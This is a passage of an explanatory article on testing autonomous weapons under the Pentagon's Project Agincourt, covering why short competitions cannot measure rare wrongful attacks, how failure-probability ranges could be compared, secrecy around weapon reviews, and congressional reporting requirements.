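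Two days after the memo, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, an effort to prepare the new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. In a letter on 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

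Their approach has an advantage, since live evidence includes failures that nobody thought to simulate. But competitions are too short to measure rare failures. If two drones each meet 50 objects that they should leave alone, and their true rates of wrongful attack are 2 and 6 per 1,000, both will finish without a wrongful attack about two times in three. The judges would then probably rank them by how many hostile drones they shot down, which could favour the drone that is readier to attack. The unrestricted version of the new weapon compared earlier would win such a contest because it misses fewer hostile drones, although its highest possible rate of wrongful attacks is about four times that of the restricted version.

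Organisers could learn much more from the same flights by requiring each company to submit the margins its software computed. Companies' margins are on different scales, but organisers could convert each company's margins into a failure-probability range and compare the ranges.

Combat provides many more engagements, under the conditions that matter and against a real opponent. But people may die while the military learns the failure rate, and its count of failures will be incomplete. If soldiers can identify only half the objects a drone destroys, they will probably notice only about half its wrongful attacks.

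If competitions and combat replace formal operational tests, the manual's requirements may not apply, because no simulator would supply results for the record. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing, however a weapon is bought. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a robotics command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already test their own weapons, so this would not be unusual, but it would make an outside check more important.

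### Has a published decision ever cited a range?

Probably no published decision to field an autonomous weapon has cited a failure-probability range, because the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of individual weapons. A spokesperson said so in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and the outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have seen such ranges in private.

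The department has a good reason for some of this secrecy. Testers must protect any simulator report that reveals a weakness an adversary could exploit. If the interceptor's report showed that wrongful attacks become much more common in thick dust, an opponent would know to fly in those conditions. Publishing only the lowest and highest failure probabilities for the weapon as a whole would reveal much less.

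Congress may see more than the public does. The Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers, according to NOTUS. Lawmakers could then ask for the range behind a fielding decision, if someone had calculated one.
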